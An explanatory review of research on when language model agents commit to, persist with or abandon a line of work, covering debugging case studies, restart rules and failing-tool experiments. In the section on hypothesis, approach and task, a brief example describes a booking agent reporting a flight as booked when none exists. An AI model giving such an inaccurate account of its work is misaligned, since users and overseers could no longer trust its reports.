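# When language model agents persist with a line of work and when they drop it

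## What does it mean for an agent to commit to a line of work or drop it?

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a file reader or a command line, reads the result and repeats, until it stops or something stops it. Companies and researchers use agents to repair software, run machine learning experiments and probe computer systems for security holes, and a single job can take hundreds of steps. When an idea fails during a job, as often happens, the agent can keep at it, try a different idea, start over, ask someone or give up. Most studies of how agents make this choice date from 2026, and they have found that some agents keep pursuing a diagnosis that their own tests have ruled out, while others abandon work that was still worth finishing.

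### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model may request a tool call, such as the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model instead writes a message to the user, which can be an answer or a question.

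Suppose a program crashes when it imports customer records with certain dates. An agent searches the code for the error message, finds it in the module that parses dates, and suspects the parser. It writes a test that feeds the parser a leap day. The test passes without reproducing the crash. The agent can now write a harder test for the parser or look at the module that stores the records.

The trajectory of such a run is the full record, in order, of every action, observation and piece of written reasoning. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, sets the budget (a cap on steps, tokens, time or money) and can end, extend or restart a run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so what looks like a model's habit may come partly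 from the harness. For instance, when the harness ends a run at its step cap, the model has not dropped the work.

Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole of the previous one. A guess that the agent wrote down at step 5 is therefore still in the prompt at step 50. But if the conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version.

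### Hypothesis, approach and task

In the import example, the agent can hold on to a hypothesis (the bug is in the date parser), an approach (patch the way the parser handles leap days) or the task itself (make the import work). Dropping a hypothesis is a normal part of inquiry, and an agent that never did so would be stuck whenever its first guess was wrong. The agent can also drop the approach but keep the hypothesis, for example by replacing the parser with a library instead of patching it. Dropping the task means stopping or asking for help.

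An agent can change one of these without changing the others, so a reader who tracks the wrong one can easily misread a run. An agent that writes ten different patches for the parser when the bug is in the storage module looks flexible, but it has changed only its approach and kept the same hypothesis. An agent can also quit the whole task because one hypothesis failed, without testing the others. And it can drop the task without admitting it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent writes at the end from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

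A "line" will mean one hypothesis or approach that an agent pursues within a task.

### Committing too soon, holding on too long, leaving too early

An agent commits to a line of work when it starts following that line alone and stops testing alternatives. Commitment is not a fault in itself, since nobody can finish a repair without at some point ceasing to consider other options. Chen and colleagues conclude that committing early to a plan makes an agent's work more coherent but more likely to fail when something happens that the plan doesn't cover. In one experiment they review, agents that planned a whole data task at the start and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reconsidered at every step, and used a third to a half as many tokens.

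Researchers can measure something like commitment within a single decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a move each time, and defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changed. The median commitment point was about halfway through the reasoning, after six changes of preference on average. When the model also announced its choice in the text, the announcement nearly always came after the commitment point, by a median of 523 tokens. The study tested one small model choosing one step at a time, which is very different from a day of debugging, but it suggests that an agent may commit to a choice well before it says so.

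Premature commitment is commitment before the agent has gathered or used evidence that would have changed its choice. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) describes it similarly, as settling early in a way that forecloses useful revision. By either definition, a quick commitment is not necessarily premature. An agent that settles on the parser after one glance has not committed prematurely if no available evidence pointed elsewhere.

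Over-persistence is continuing a line of work or a task after the agent's own evidence shows that it cannot succeed. This definition judges the agent by what it had observed at the time, not by hindsight. An agent that spends forty steps in a dead end was unlucky, but did not over-persist, if nothing it observed showed that it was in one.

Premature abandonment is dropping a line of work or a task when continuing was still worthwhile. It is the hardest of these errors to detect because the agent never took the steps that would have revealed it. An observer has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had continued, for example by using the prefix value, which is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point with its remaining budget.

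### What a final score leaves out

Benchmarks mostly record whether the end product passes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, gives agents real bug reports from Python projects and runs the project's tests on the result. Under such a scheme, an agent that fails the import task scores zero regardless of how it failed. It may have decided the parser was at fault without opening the storage module. It may have tested the parser, found no fault in it, and kept patching it. It may have found the fault in the storage module and quit with the repair half written, or run out of budget in the middle of sensible work.

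Two agents can also get the same score for a success after working very differently. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that both repaired the same fault in pytest, a Python testing tool. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, took 10 steps, and none of its actions failed. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many successful runs were messy. They scored 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks from eight models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Codex versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3). They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", meaning runs that produced a working patch but involved blind retries, cycles of breaking and re-fixing, missing verification or a jumbled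 order of work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. The exact figure deserves some caution because it depends on a cutoff that the researchers chose on a pilot sample. They also scored each run by comparing it with other passing runs of the same task, so a sensible but unusual route could lose points.

Repeating the run and checking for agreement does not fix the problem with the score. Mehta and Datta gave Llama-3.1-70B ten attempts at each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. It got 64 of them right every time and 23 wrong every time. At the fourth step, the model's internal states were about as similar across runs on the questions it consistently got wrong as on those it answered well, so this similarity does little to show whether the answer an agent has settled on is right.

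### A bug in one of two modules

A small calculation shows what good timing looks like. Say the import bug is either in module A, the parser, or in module B, the storage code, and the error message makes A the likelier place, with probability 0.8. A probe (a targeted test, say) finds the bug 60% of the time when aimed at the right module and never when aimed at the wrong one. A failed probe of A therefore counts against A, but not decisively, because a probe misses a bug that is really there 40% of the time. After $k$ failed probes of A, Bayes' rule gives

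$$P(A \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4^k}{0.8 \times 0.4^k + 0.2}$$

The chance that the next probe of a module finds the bug is the belief that the bug is in that module, times 0.6. The last column halves the chance for B to cover a case, discussed below, in which moving to B takes as much effort as a probe.

| Failed probes of A | Belief in A | Chance next probe of A finds the bug | Chance next probe of B finds it | Chance for B per unit of cost, if moving costs one probe |
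|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

If a try at A takes as long as a try at B, the agent should try A again after one failure and switch to B after the second. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives the general rule for any number of hiding places, which is that the searcher should look next wherever the chance of finding the target on that look, divided by the time the look takes, is highest. Blackwell and Black independently showed by the mid-1960s that this order minimises the expected search time. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes the same updating for a lost airliner, where planners use each unsuccessful stretch of searching to revise the map of likely locations before they plan the next.

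An agent that switches to B may still return to A. If the first probe of B also fails, the belief in A rises back to 0.62 and the next probe should go to A. The best order is A, A, B, A, B and so on. When a search is going well, an agent that seems to have dropped a line has often only set it aside for later.

Leaving A slightly too early or too late makes little difference here. An agent that searches in the best order can expect to need roughly 2.7 more probes after the first failure, and the same after the second. Leaving A one probe too early adds about 0.14 of a probe to that, and leaving one probe too late adds about 0.13. Never leaving A is far worse, because the agent then never finds the bug in the 20% of cases where it is in B.

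Moving to B usually takes effort, though, because the agent has to read unfamiliar files and learn how the storage code behaves. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, remarked that it is hard to imagine a relevant economic decision in which moving between alternatives costs nothing. Suppose the move takes as much effort as one probe, so that the first probe of B takes two units. After two failures, A now offers 0.23 per unit against 0.18 for B, so the agent should stay with A. After a third failure, it should switch to B. Dividing by effort is only a shortcut here, since the agent makes the move once, can then probe B repeatedly, and has to spend the effort again if it returns to A. But working through all the later moves also gives a switch after the third failure. An observer who forgot the effort of switching would wrongly call the third probe of A over-persistence.

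The quality of the probe matters even more. If a probe finds the bug 90% of the time, one failure is enough to justify switching. If it finds the bug 30% of the time and switching takes no extra effort, the agent should stay with A through four failures. So neither the number of failed attempts nor the length of a run is enough on its own to show that an agent chose wrongly.

### When to continue

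An agent should generally continue a line of work as long as the expected gain from the next step is worth the effort and greater than the gain from the best alternative use of that effort. The alternatives include switching to another line, restarting, asking the user a question and stopping. Effort already spent should not affect the decision, and past failures should affect it only insofar as they change the estimated chance of success.

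When the agent can keep its best result so far and only has to decide whether to try again, the rule becomes a threshold. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) takes this rule from the Pandora's Box problem, in which a decision-maker pays a fee to open each box, doesn't know the reward inside beforehand, and keeps the best one found. The threshold is the reward at which the expected improvement from opening one more box equals the fee. If an attempt at a task is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, and each attempt deducts 0.02 from the final reward, the threshold is 0.8. The agent tries again if its best score is below 0.8 and stops if it is above. Long engineering tasks need a richer model that includes headroom, the distance between the best score so far and a reference level.

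### Why agents find this hard

The calculation is easy once the numbers are known. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a version of Pandora's Box in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can check a box, which shrinks the eventual reward, or commit to one. The paper compares checking a box to writing a unit test, and committing to one to attempting a fix straight away. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box once its probability exceeds the fraction of the reward that remains after a check, and otherwise to check that box. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, followed this policy in 23% of cases when it did not know the starting probabilities and in 94% when the prompt stated them. The low figure is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the model lacked information that the policy requires. A debugging agent is in the same position,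 since nobody tells it figures like the 0.8 or the 60%.

It could estimate them, but the same experiments give some reason to doubt the estimates. When Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was of answering factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 0.62 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted on separate questions reduced the error to 0.03.

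Besides getting noisy feedback, an agent may not notice that a tool has failed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give examples of this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a study of more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models. In one, a shell command stops with "permission denied" and the agent carries on as if it had worked. In another, a database's column names change and the agent keeps writing queries for the old ones. In the two-module example, a probe that never ran provides no evidence, so the belief in A should stay at 0.8. An agent that counts two such probes as failures and moves to B has dropped a good line of work without any evidence against it.

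Many tasks also lack a quick way to check whether a line of work is any good. Software at least has tests that pass or fail, but in research, Anthropic notes, experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and the source material keeps changing. An agent three hours into a literature question may be unable to judge its current approach without more effort than the answer is worth.

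## When does a coding agent lock onto a wrong diagnosis?

A failed repair usually becomes visible when a test fails or the agent submits a patch that fixes nothing, which may be dozens of steps after the mistake that caused it. Researchers usually look for that mistake by asking a person or another language model to read the trajectory and mark the first wrong step. But a reader judges with hindsight and cannot know whether the agent would have recovered. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of recovery directly. They restarted an agent from many points in its own failed runs, let it continue many times from each point, and counted the successes.

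### Restarting a failed run from the middle

The researchers return the agent to step 20 by rerunning the first 20 recorded commands in a clean copy of the task's software environment. After each command, they check that the output and the changed files match the record. They then give the model only the original messages up to step 20 and let it continue with a new random seed, so it may choose differently this time. The new ending counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's own tests.

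The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of the prefix value at step 20. Formally,

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left})$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $B$ is the total budget, which was 100 steps in this study. Before the first step, $V$ equals the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The drop at step $t$ is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$, and the drops in a failed run add up to the pass rate at the start. If an agent starts at 0.5 and loses 0.4 at a single step, that step accounts for 80% of the failure. A drop can also be negative, which means that the agent improved its position.

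Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop in $V$ the decisive step. A failure is a cliff if that drop makes up at least half of all the losses in the run, and erosion if the losses are more spread out. The point of no return is the earliest step from which $V$ stays close to zero, which in practice meant 95% confidence that $V$ was no higher than 0.15. With 24 continuations, a step meets that standard only if none of them succeeds.

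This method takes a lot of computing. The researchers ran eight continuations at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that, then looked more closely wherever $V$ fell sharply. A failed run needed an average of 331 continuations.

### A sudden loss and a slow one

In one run, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix the spacing of subfigures in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. It confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the code of the `SubFigure` class. Of 32 continuations from this point, 9 repaired the bug. At step 6, the agent wrote that a different class, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing, and ran a `find` command to look for it. None of the 32 continuations from this point succeeded. If the chance of success were the same at both steps, a difference this large would occur about once in a thousand times. The agent made its first edit at step 23, saw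 its first explicit sign of failure at step 31, and kept working until step 57.

A `find` command only lists files, so it did no damage. The thought that came with it is more likely to have done the harm, because every continuation from step 6 has that thought in its prompt. None of 16 continuations from the start of the run succeeded, so the agent had apparently improved its odds by reading the right class, then lost that gain by turning to the wrong one. This looks like premature commitment, since the agent had already read the useful code when it chose `GridSpec`.

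When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a full 100 steps from each point, instead of only the steps that remained, the largest drop in this run moved from step 6 to step 41. They ran only eight continuations per point, so one or two lucky successes could have moved the drop. But the agent may also have been able to recover from its wrong turn when it had more steps.

A run on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows the slower pattern. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded. By step 7 the agent thought that `cancel()`, a function that simplifies fractions, was introducing an invalid value into the calculation. This diagnosis was also wrong, but 20 of 32 continuations from step 7 still succeeded. The agent's chances of success then fell over about twenty steps as it pursued the idea. The largest single drop made up only 20% of the loss, compared with 95% in the matplotlib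 run. The agent reached the point of no return at step 28, six steps before it first edited the code.

A wrong theory about where a bug comes from can lock an agent in immediately or only after the agent has spent a long time on it. In the SymPy run, the agent was not yet locked in at step 7, because most continuations from that point still recovered.

### How 47 failures unfolded

Shen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent. The agent succeeded in 68% of these runs. They then built curves for 47 of its failed runs, and for 60 failed runs by a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its runs.

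Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs, where a single step did at least half the damage, and 30 were erosion, where no single step did. The smaller model's proportions were similar, with 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion. The cutoff of one half is arbitrary, and four of the 17 cliffs sit right on it. Cliffs were more common in short runs. They made up 9 of 17 failures in the group with the shortest runs and 8 of 30 among the rest.

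The decisive step tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the agent usually took its largest loss while it was still exploring. Most decisive steps (81%) were reads, but reads made up 75% of all steps, so this is little evidence that reading is risky. The evidence that a wrong diagnosis is typically to blame comes from four runs that the researchers examined step by step. A wrong diagnosis plausibly explains the other runs too, but the researchers did not show this for each one.

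The point of no return came a median of two steps after the decisive step on cliffs. On erosions the gap was 13 steps, which leaves more time to intervene.

Agents sometimes recovered from a bad line of work without help. In a run on Requests, a library for fetching web pages, only 1 of 24 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but 4 of 8 did from step 10. But at step 24 the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. Its success rate fell from 6 of 16 continuations to 2 of 24. Writing a test is normally good practice, but here it committed the agent further to the wrong explanation.

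### What a reader of the trajectory misses

Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read each of the 47 failed runs and marked the earliest mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, and in 26 answers the model found no mistake. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 107 (66%) of the 162 steps they marked. On the matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed.

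The two GPT-6 models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human with a software engineering background made that error in only one of the ten, but did little better at finding the decisive step. Of the 23 steps the human marked in failed runs, two were at the largest drop.

These results somewhat understate how well the readers did. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it picked out the true largest drop in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%. In an erosion, several drops are close in size, which makes the largest hard to identify. And because they tested most marked steps with only 16 continuations on each side, they could easily have missed a small but real drop. Still, one failure in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, shows that a wrong turn may leave little trace in the transcript. None of the four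 models found a mistake in it. Yet the agent had lost the task at step 19, and when the researchers restarted the task from scratch with a limit of the 81 steps that remained, it succeeded seven times out of eight.

### When a restart is worth more than continuing

If the agent abandons a run after step $t$ and starts again, it has $B - t$ steps left. Write $R(x, b)$ for the chance that a fresh run of task $x$ succeeds within $b$ steps. The agent should restart when

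$$R(x, B - t) > V(h_t)$$

This is the rule from the previous section, with a fresh start as the alternative to the current line of work. Shen and colleagues required a margin of at least 0.10 before restarting, to allow for noise.

Under the rule, the agent in the SymPy run would restart at step 17. At that point, continuing would have succeeded about 38% of the time, and a fresh run 50%. The agent would be right to restart, even though its current line still had a fair chance and the point of no return was eleven steps away. The average run on these tasks takes 61 steps, so an agent that waits until step 50 to restart seldom has time to finish.

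The researchers first used their existing data to estimate how much various restart policies would help. The figures below are the expected success of a random run on the affected tasks.

| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| At the mistake marked by one of the four models | 0.36 to 0.41 |
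| Always at step 10 | 0.37 |
| Always at step 50 | 0.05 |

The gain from 0.44 to 0.57 assumes that a policy based on $V$ never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Shen and colleagues had to assume this because they built curves only for failed runs. They did not make the same assumption for the policies that follow the models' marks, which explains most of those policies' disadvantage. On failed runs alone, restarting where either GPT-6 model marked a mistake led to success 32% of the time, slightly more often than restarting at the measured point (29%). But those models cannot distinguish failing runs from succeeding ones, so following their marks would also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

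A second experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers actually restarted the agent eight times for each of the 30 failed runs in which the rule called for a restart. The agent succeeded in 39% of the new runs, compared with 26% when it continued from the points where the rule called for a restart.

The average combines two different groups. In 13 of the 30 cases, the rule triggered a "restart" at step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting at that point is the same as continuing, and the rule triggered it only because the estimates were noisy. As expected, the new runs in this group did no better than continuing (26% against 27%). In the other 17 cases, the agent was already partway through the task, and restarting raised its success rate from 25% to 49%. So when the measurements identify a run that has gone wrong, restarting helps more than the average suggests.

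Running hundreds of continuations to decide whether to restart one job is impractical. A practical controller would need a way to estimate $V$ with little compute while the agent works. A later section covers failure predictors, which are meant to do this.

### Failures that the method cannot examine

The method is informative only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If an agent never solves a task, $V$ is near zero from the start and no step can lower it much. If it almost always succeeds, a failure is an accident, and most continuations succeed until late in the failed run. Shen and colleagues therefore used only the 21 tasks, out of 150, that Qwen3.6-27B solved in two to six of its eight attempts. It solved 77 of the others in all eight attempts and 28 in none. The agent may lock onto wrong diagnoses most stubbornly on the tasks it never solves, but the curves can't show this because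 those tasks were excluded.

The researchers also excluded 24 of the 94 runs they tried to replay because they could not reproduce them exactly. The usual cause was a command that printed something different each time, such as a random token.

The step budget also complicates these results. Each continuation has only the steps that remained in the original run, so $V$ can fall just because few steps are left. This matters most for Qwen3.5-9B. About 58% of its continuations used up their budget, well above the study's 35% limit for trusting the results, so its 40 erosions may partly reflect a shortage of steps. The share was 31% for Qwen3.6-27B. Both are fairly small models from one family, and the larger one ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Stronger agents may make fewer wrong turns or recover from them more often.

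### How the first search narrows the rest

The curves show when an agent fails a task but not why it settled on the wrong diagnosis. Studies of distributed systems, in which programs on several machines work together, offer some clues. A fault in one part of such a system often produces symptoms in another, so the most obvious place to look is often the wrong one.

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bugs from 11 such systems. The agent has to name the blocks of code that cause the failure, but not repair them. The best of the 17 combinations of model and harness tested, GPT-6 Astra in mini-swe-agent, found 72.6% of the faulty blocks, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.8%. But Astra's score depended heavily on the wording of the bug report. Among reports without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed), it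 found 94.8% of the blocks when the text named a faulty function and 65.6% when the text named neither the function nor its file. GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, found 44.9% on those harder reports, so newer models have narrowed the gap but have not closed it.

Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to what they call tunnel vision, in which an agent settles on a plausible local explanation and keeps adding to it. One of their examples is a bug in ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate. The bug report is mostly about how servers elect a leader and form a quorum, and agents often search only the `quorum` directory. The faulty code, which keeps outdated data in memory after a shutdown, is one directory up, so they miss it and produce a coherent explanation based on the wrong code.

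In another ZooKeeper bug, successful and failed runs all opened the same log file early on, but a small difference in how they searched it determined which runs saw the decisive error. The successful runs searched for the word "Exception" and found that error. The failed runs searched for messages about elections, or read particular lines, and found other errors that were only temporary.

This may help explain why the same model can reach different diagnoses of the same bug. On 29 of the 120 bugs, GPT-5.4 did not open the same source file first in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra's coverage varied substantially between attempts on 14 of them.

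Jiang and colleagues estimated how often agents move on from their starting point by comparing the first two source files an agent opened with the files in its final diagnosis. They counted a run as a "late recovery" if the two sets had no files in common. This happened in 26 of 124 runs (21%), and in only 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%). They conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis.

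The figures support a weaker conclusion. If 9 of the 26 late recoveries were successes, the other 17 came from the 44 unsuccessful runs. Unsuccessful agents therefore moved away from their first files 39% of the time, more often than successful ones did, and still got the answer wrong. Success does usually depend on starting in the right place, but that may be partly because the right place is easier to find when the bug is easy. An agent may also open a file without believing that the bug is in it. And 103 of the 124 runs used the OpenCode harness, which the main comparison paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so the rate may not hold for the newest models.

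### When accurate evidence misleads

If agents get stuck because they start in the wrong place, better evidence at the outset should help. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on bugs from 13 distributed systems, this time asking agents to repair them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, each attempted the 31 hardest bugs twice, once with only the code and a description of the symptom, and once with a few short notes as well. These notes included evidence such as a log excerpt, a stack trace or a pointer to suspicious code, but did not give away the fix.

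The good evidence in the notes raised the overall pass rate from 31% to 50%. Agents also committed sooner, making their first edit at step 21 on average instead of step 32.

The notes may occasionally have done harm. Across 310 pairs of attempts, 72 went from failure to success when the agent had the notes, and 13 went from success to failure. Misleading evidence doesn't explain all 13, because each model tried each bug only once per condition, and agents are inconsistent enough that some would have failed a second attempt even without the notes.

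In one case, evidence did mislead an agent. The bug in Kvrocks, a database, was that a thread copying data to another server got stuck while writing to a network connection. The notes accurately recorded that a failing test had measured disk growth above a 512 MB threshold. By coincidence, 512 MB is also the default size limit of the database's write-ahead log, a file that records changes before the database applies them. Claude Opus 4.6 took the match as a clue and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code.

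Yan and colleagues explain such cases by what they call abstraction distance, the number of causal steps between what the agent observes and the code at fault. An accurate observation narrows the search when this distance is short, but can lock the agent onto the wrong part of the system when it is long. They base the idea on three cases, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding, but it fits the ZooKeeper bug with the `quorum` directory well.

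### Anchoring in cloud failures

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for fixation in agents' written reasoning. They gave six open models sets of alerts from simulated failures in cloud software and asked for the three most likely causes. The models were older and mostly small, including Llama 3.3, Command R+ and two sizes of Qwen 3. GPT-5 then labelled the errors in 3,073 of the resulting records, using a list of 16 types. Two of these types are relevant to lock-in. "Anchoring bias" means settling too early on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives. "Failure to update belief" means keeping a claim after later evidence has contradicted it.

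Anchoring and similar errors were more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. Records with either anchoring or a failure to update had correct answers less often than records without that error, by at least 15 percentage points in absolute terms and at least 45% in relative terms.

These models also often became more accurate when Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about calls between services. With the alerts present, the models had tended to focus on which service called which and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. Like the 512 MB threshold in Kvrocks, these alerts were genuine evidence that drew attention away from the cause.

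Anchoring is only correlated with wrong answers, though. A confusing incident could make a model both more likely to keep its first diagnosis and more likely to be wrong, so eliminating anchoring might gain much less than 15 points. The restart experiments avoid this problem because they compare the same agent on the same task, one step apart. But they cannot show whether a run failed because the agent ignored reasons to reconsider or because it never found any.

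## Do agents stop when their own evidence says a line has failed?

To tell these two cases apart, researchers need to know both how the agent judged its evidence and what it did next. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, recorded both while agents used a search tool that failed on purpose. The agents nearly always recognised that the tool's results were useless, but most of them kept using it. This is an evidence-action gap, a difference between what an agent does and what its evidence supports, or what the agent judges it to support.

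### A search tool that fails on purpose

The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. An agent could search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword in the article it had found, or finish with an answer. It could take at most eight actions. To make the tool fail, the researchers replaced its result with a paragraph from an unrelated question, so the agent received ordinary but unhelpful text.

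Each question came with six failure patterns: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, worked for two results and then failed, or failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. An agent that abandons the tool at the first useless result does badly when the tool later recovers, and an agent that never abandons it spends its whole budget on a tool that never recovers. Both errors lower average success over the six patterns.

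After each result, the researchers recorded a judgement, a belief and an action. For the judgement, they copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. Neither the question nor the reply was added to the original agent's conversation. For the belief, they asked another copy how likely it was to succeed if it kept searching, and how likely if it answered immediately. The action was what the original agent did next.

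Asking a copy of the agent is slightly artificial, because the agent might not have formed a judgement without the question. But agents often wrote a judgement in their own reasoning too, and for the four open-weight models that judgement matched the copy's reply 87–96% of the time.

### Separating evidence from the clock

An agent can stop at a sensible moment for a reason unrelated to the evidence. For example, if an agent always answers at its sixth action and its tool has failed from the start, it will have seen five useless results before answering, and an observer might think the fifth one made it stop.

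Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step. Let $t$ be the number of results so far, and $s$ the number of results in a row, up to the latest, that the agent judged useless. Their time-matched contrast is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\,\big[\Pr(\text{answer} \mid t,\ s = t) - \Pr(\text{answer} \mid t,\ 1 \le s \le t-2)\big]$$

where the weights $w_t$ favour steps with more data. The first probability covers runs in which every result so far looked useless. The second covers runs in which the latest result looked useless but an earlier one looked useful.

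An agent scores about zero if it stops based on elapsed time or only at the deadline, and above zero if it stops because useless results have piled up. A negative score means the agent is more likely to answer when it has found something useful. This can be sensible, since half the evidence may be enough for a good guess. To allow for this, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from the effect of accumulating useless ones.

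### Accurate judgements and few stops

The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to use search. Agents judged a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. This range excludes Claude Sonnet 5, because the researchers did not save most of its judgements.

Most of the agents did not call everything useless. When they first retrieved a paragraph with facts they needed, four of them called it useful 77–98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1 called 89% of genuine results useless, so we can learn little from its judgements.

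Five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions after five useless judgements in a row from a tool that never recovered. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292 questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the remaining questions, the five agents nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Agents that kept using a failing tool could often have answered from memory. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after its fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without that intervention, it answered only one of them. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 15–17% of the time when they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time when they continued. These figures depend on the tool never recovering after a fifth failure, which an agent could not have known in advance.

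Additional useless results made almost no difference to when the small models stopped. The time-matched contrast was slightly negative for all four open-weight models, between −0.02 and −0.11. In the statistical model that separates the two influences, each additional useless result lowered the small models' chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

Unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss, so the researchers also tested unhelpful results that were on topic. The open-weight models judged these less accurately, but after judging five results useless, they still answered on only 2–23% of questions. The main pattern also held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task.

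A similar gap appears when models decide whether to use a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one arise after the model's internal states represent the need.

### Could it be reasonable to keep searching?

The original prompt left out the limit of eight actions, the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and the option to answer from memory. An agent might sensibly have thought that a guess was worse than no answer, which would have left more searching as the only acceptable option. Zhang and colleagues tested this and several other innocent explanations.

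The first intervention was to tell agents that they could answer from their own knowledge. This barely affected Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often too early. On questions where the tool recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any genuine result 55% of the time.

Next, the researchers also stated the budget, added a countdown, and explained that an unanswered question counted as wrong. This is the most direct test of whether agents kept going because they thought stopping meant failure, since running out of actions was now explicitly a failure and answering was not. The small models answered more often, but 51–79% of their answers on a failing tool came at the last action. When the budget was doubled to 16 actions, these models typically waited until the sixteenth to answer and made about twice as many searches, without succeeding more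 often.

Waiting until the deadline is reasonable if searches carry no penalty and the tool might recover. The researchers therefore gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.05 for each search. The small models still waited until the deadline to answer, so neither the lack of a penalty nor reluctance to stop can fully explain their behaviour.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted very differently to the same prompt. It answered 98.5% of the questions where the tool was failing, up from almost none, and its average success rose from 52% to 66%. This suggests that much of its earlier persistence came from unclear instructions. Its contrast was close to zero, so it was not counting useless results, but it did better than when the harness stopped it after five. The researchers did not test Haiku with the budget alone, so the improvement may have come from the price, the deadline or the permission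 to guess.

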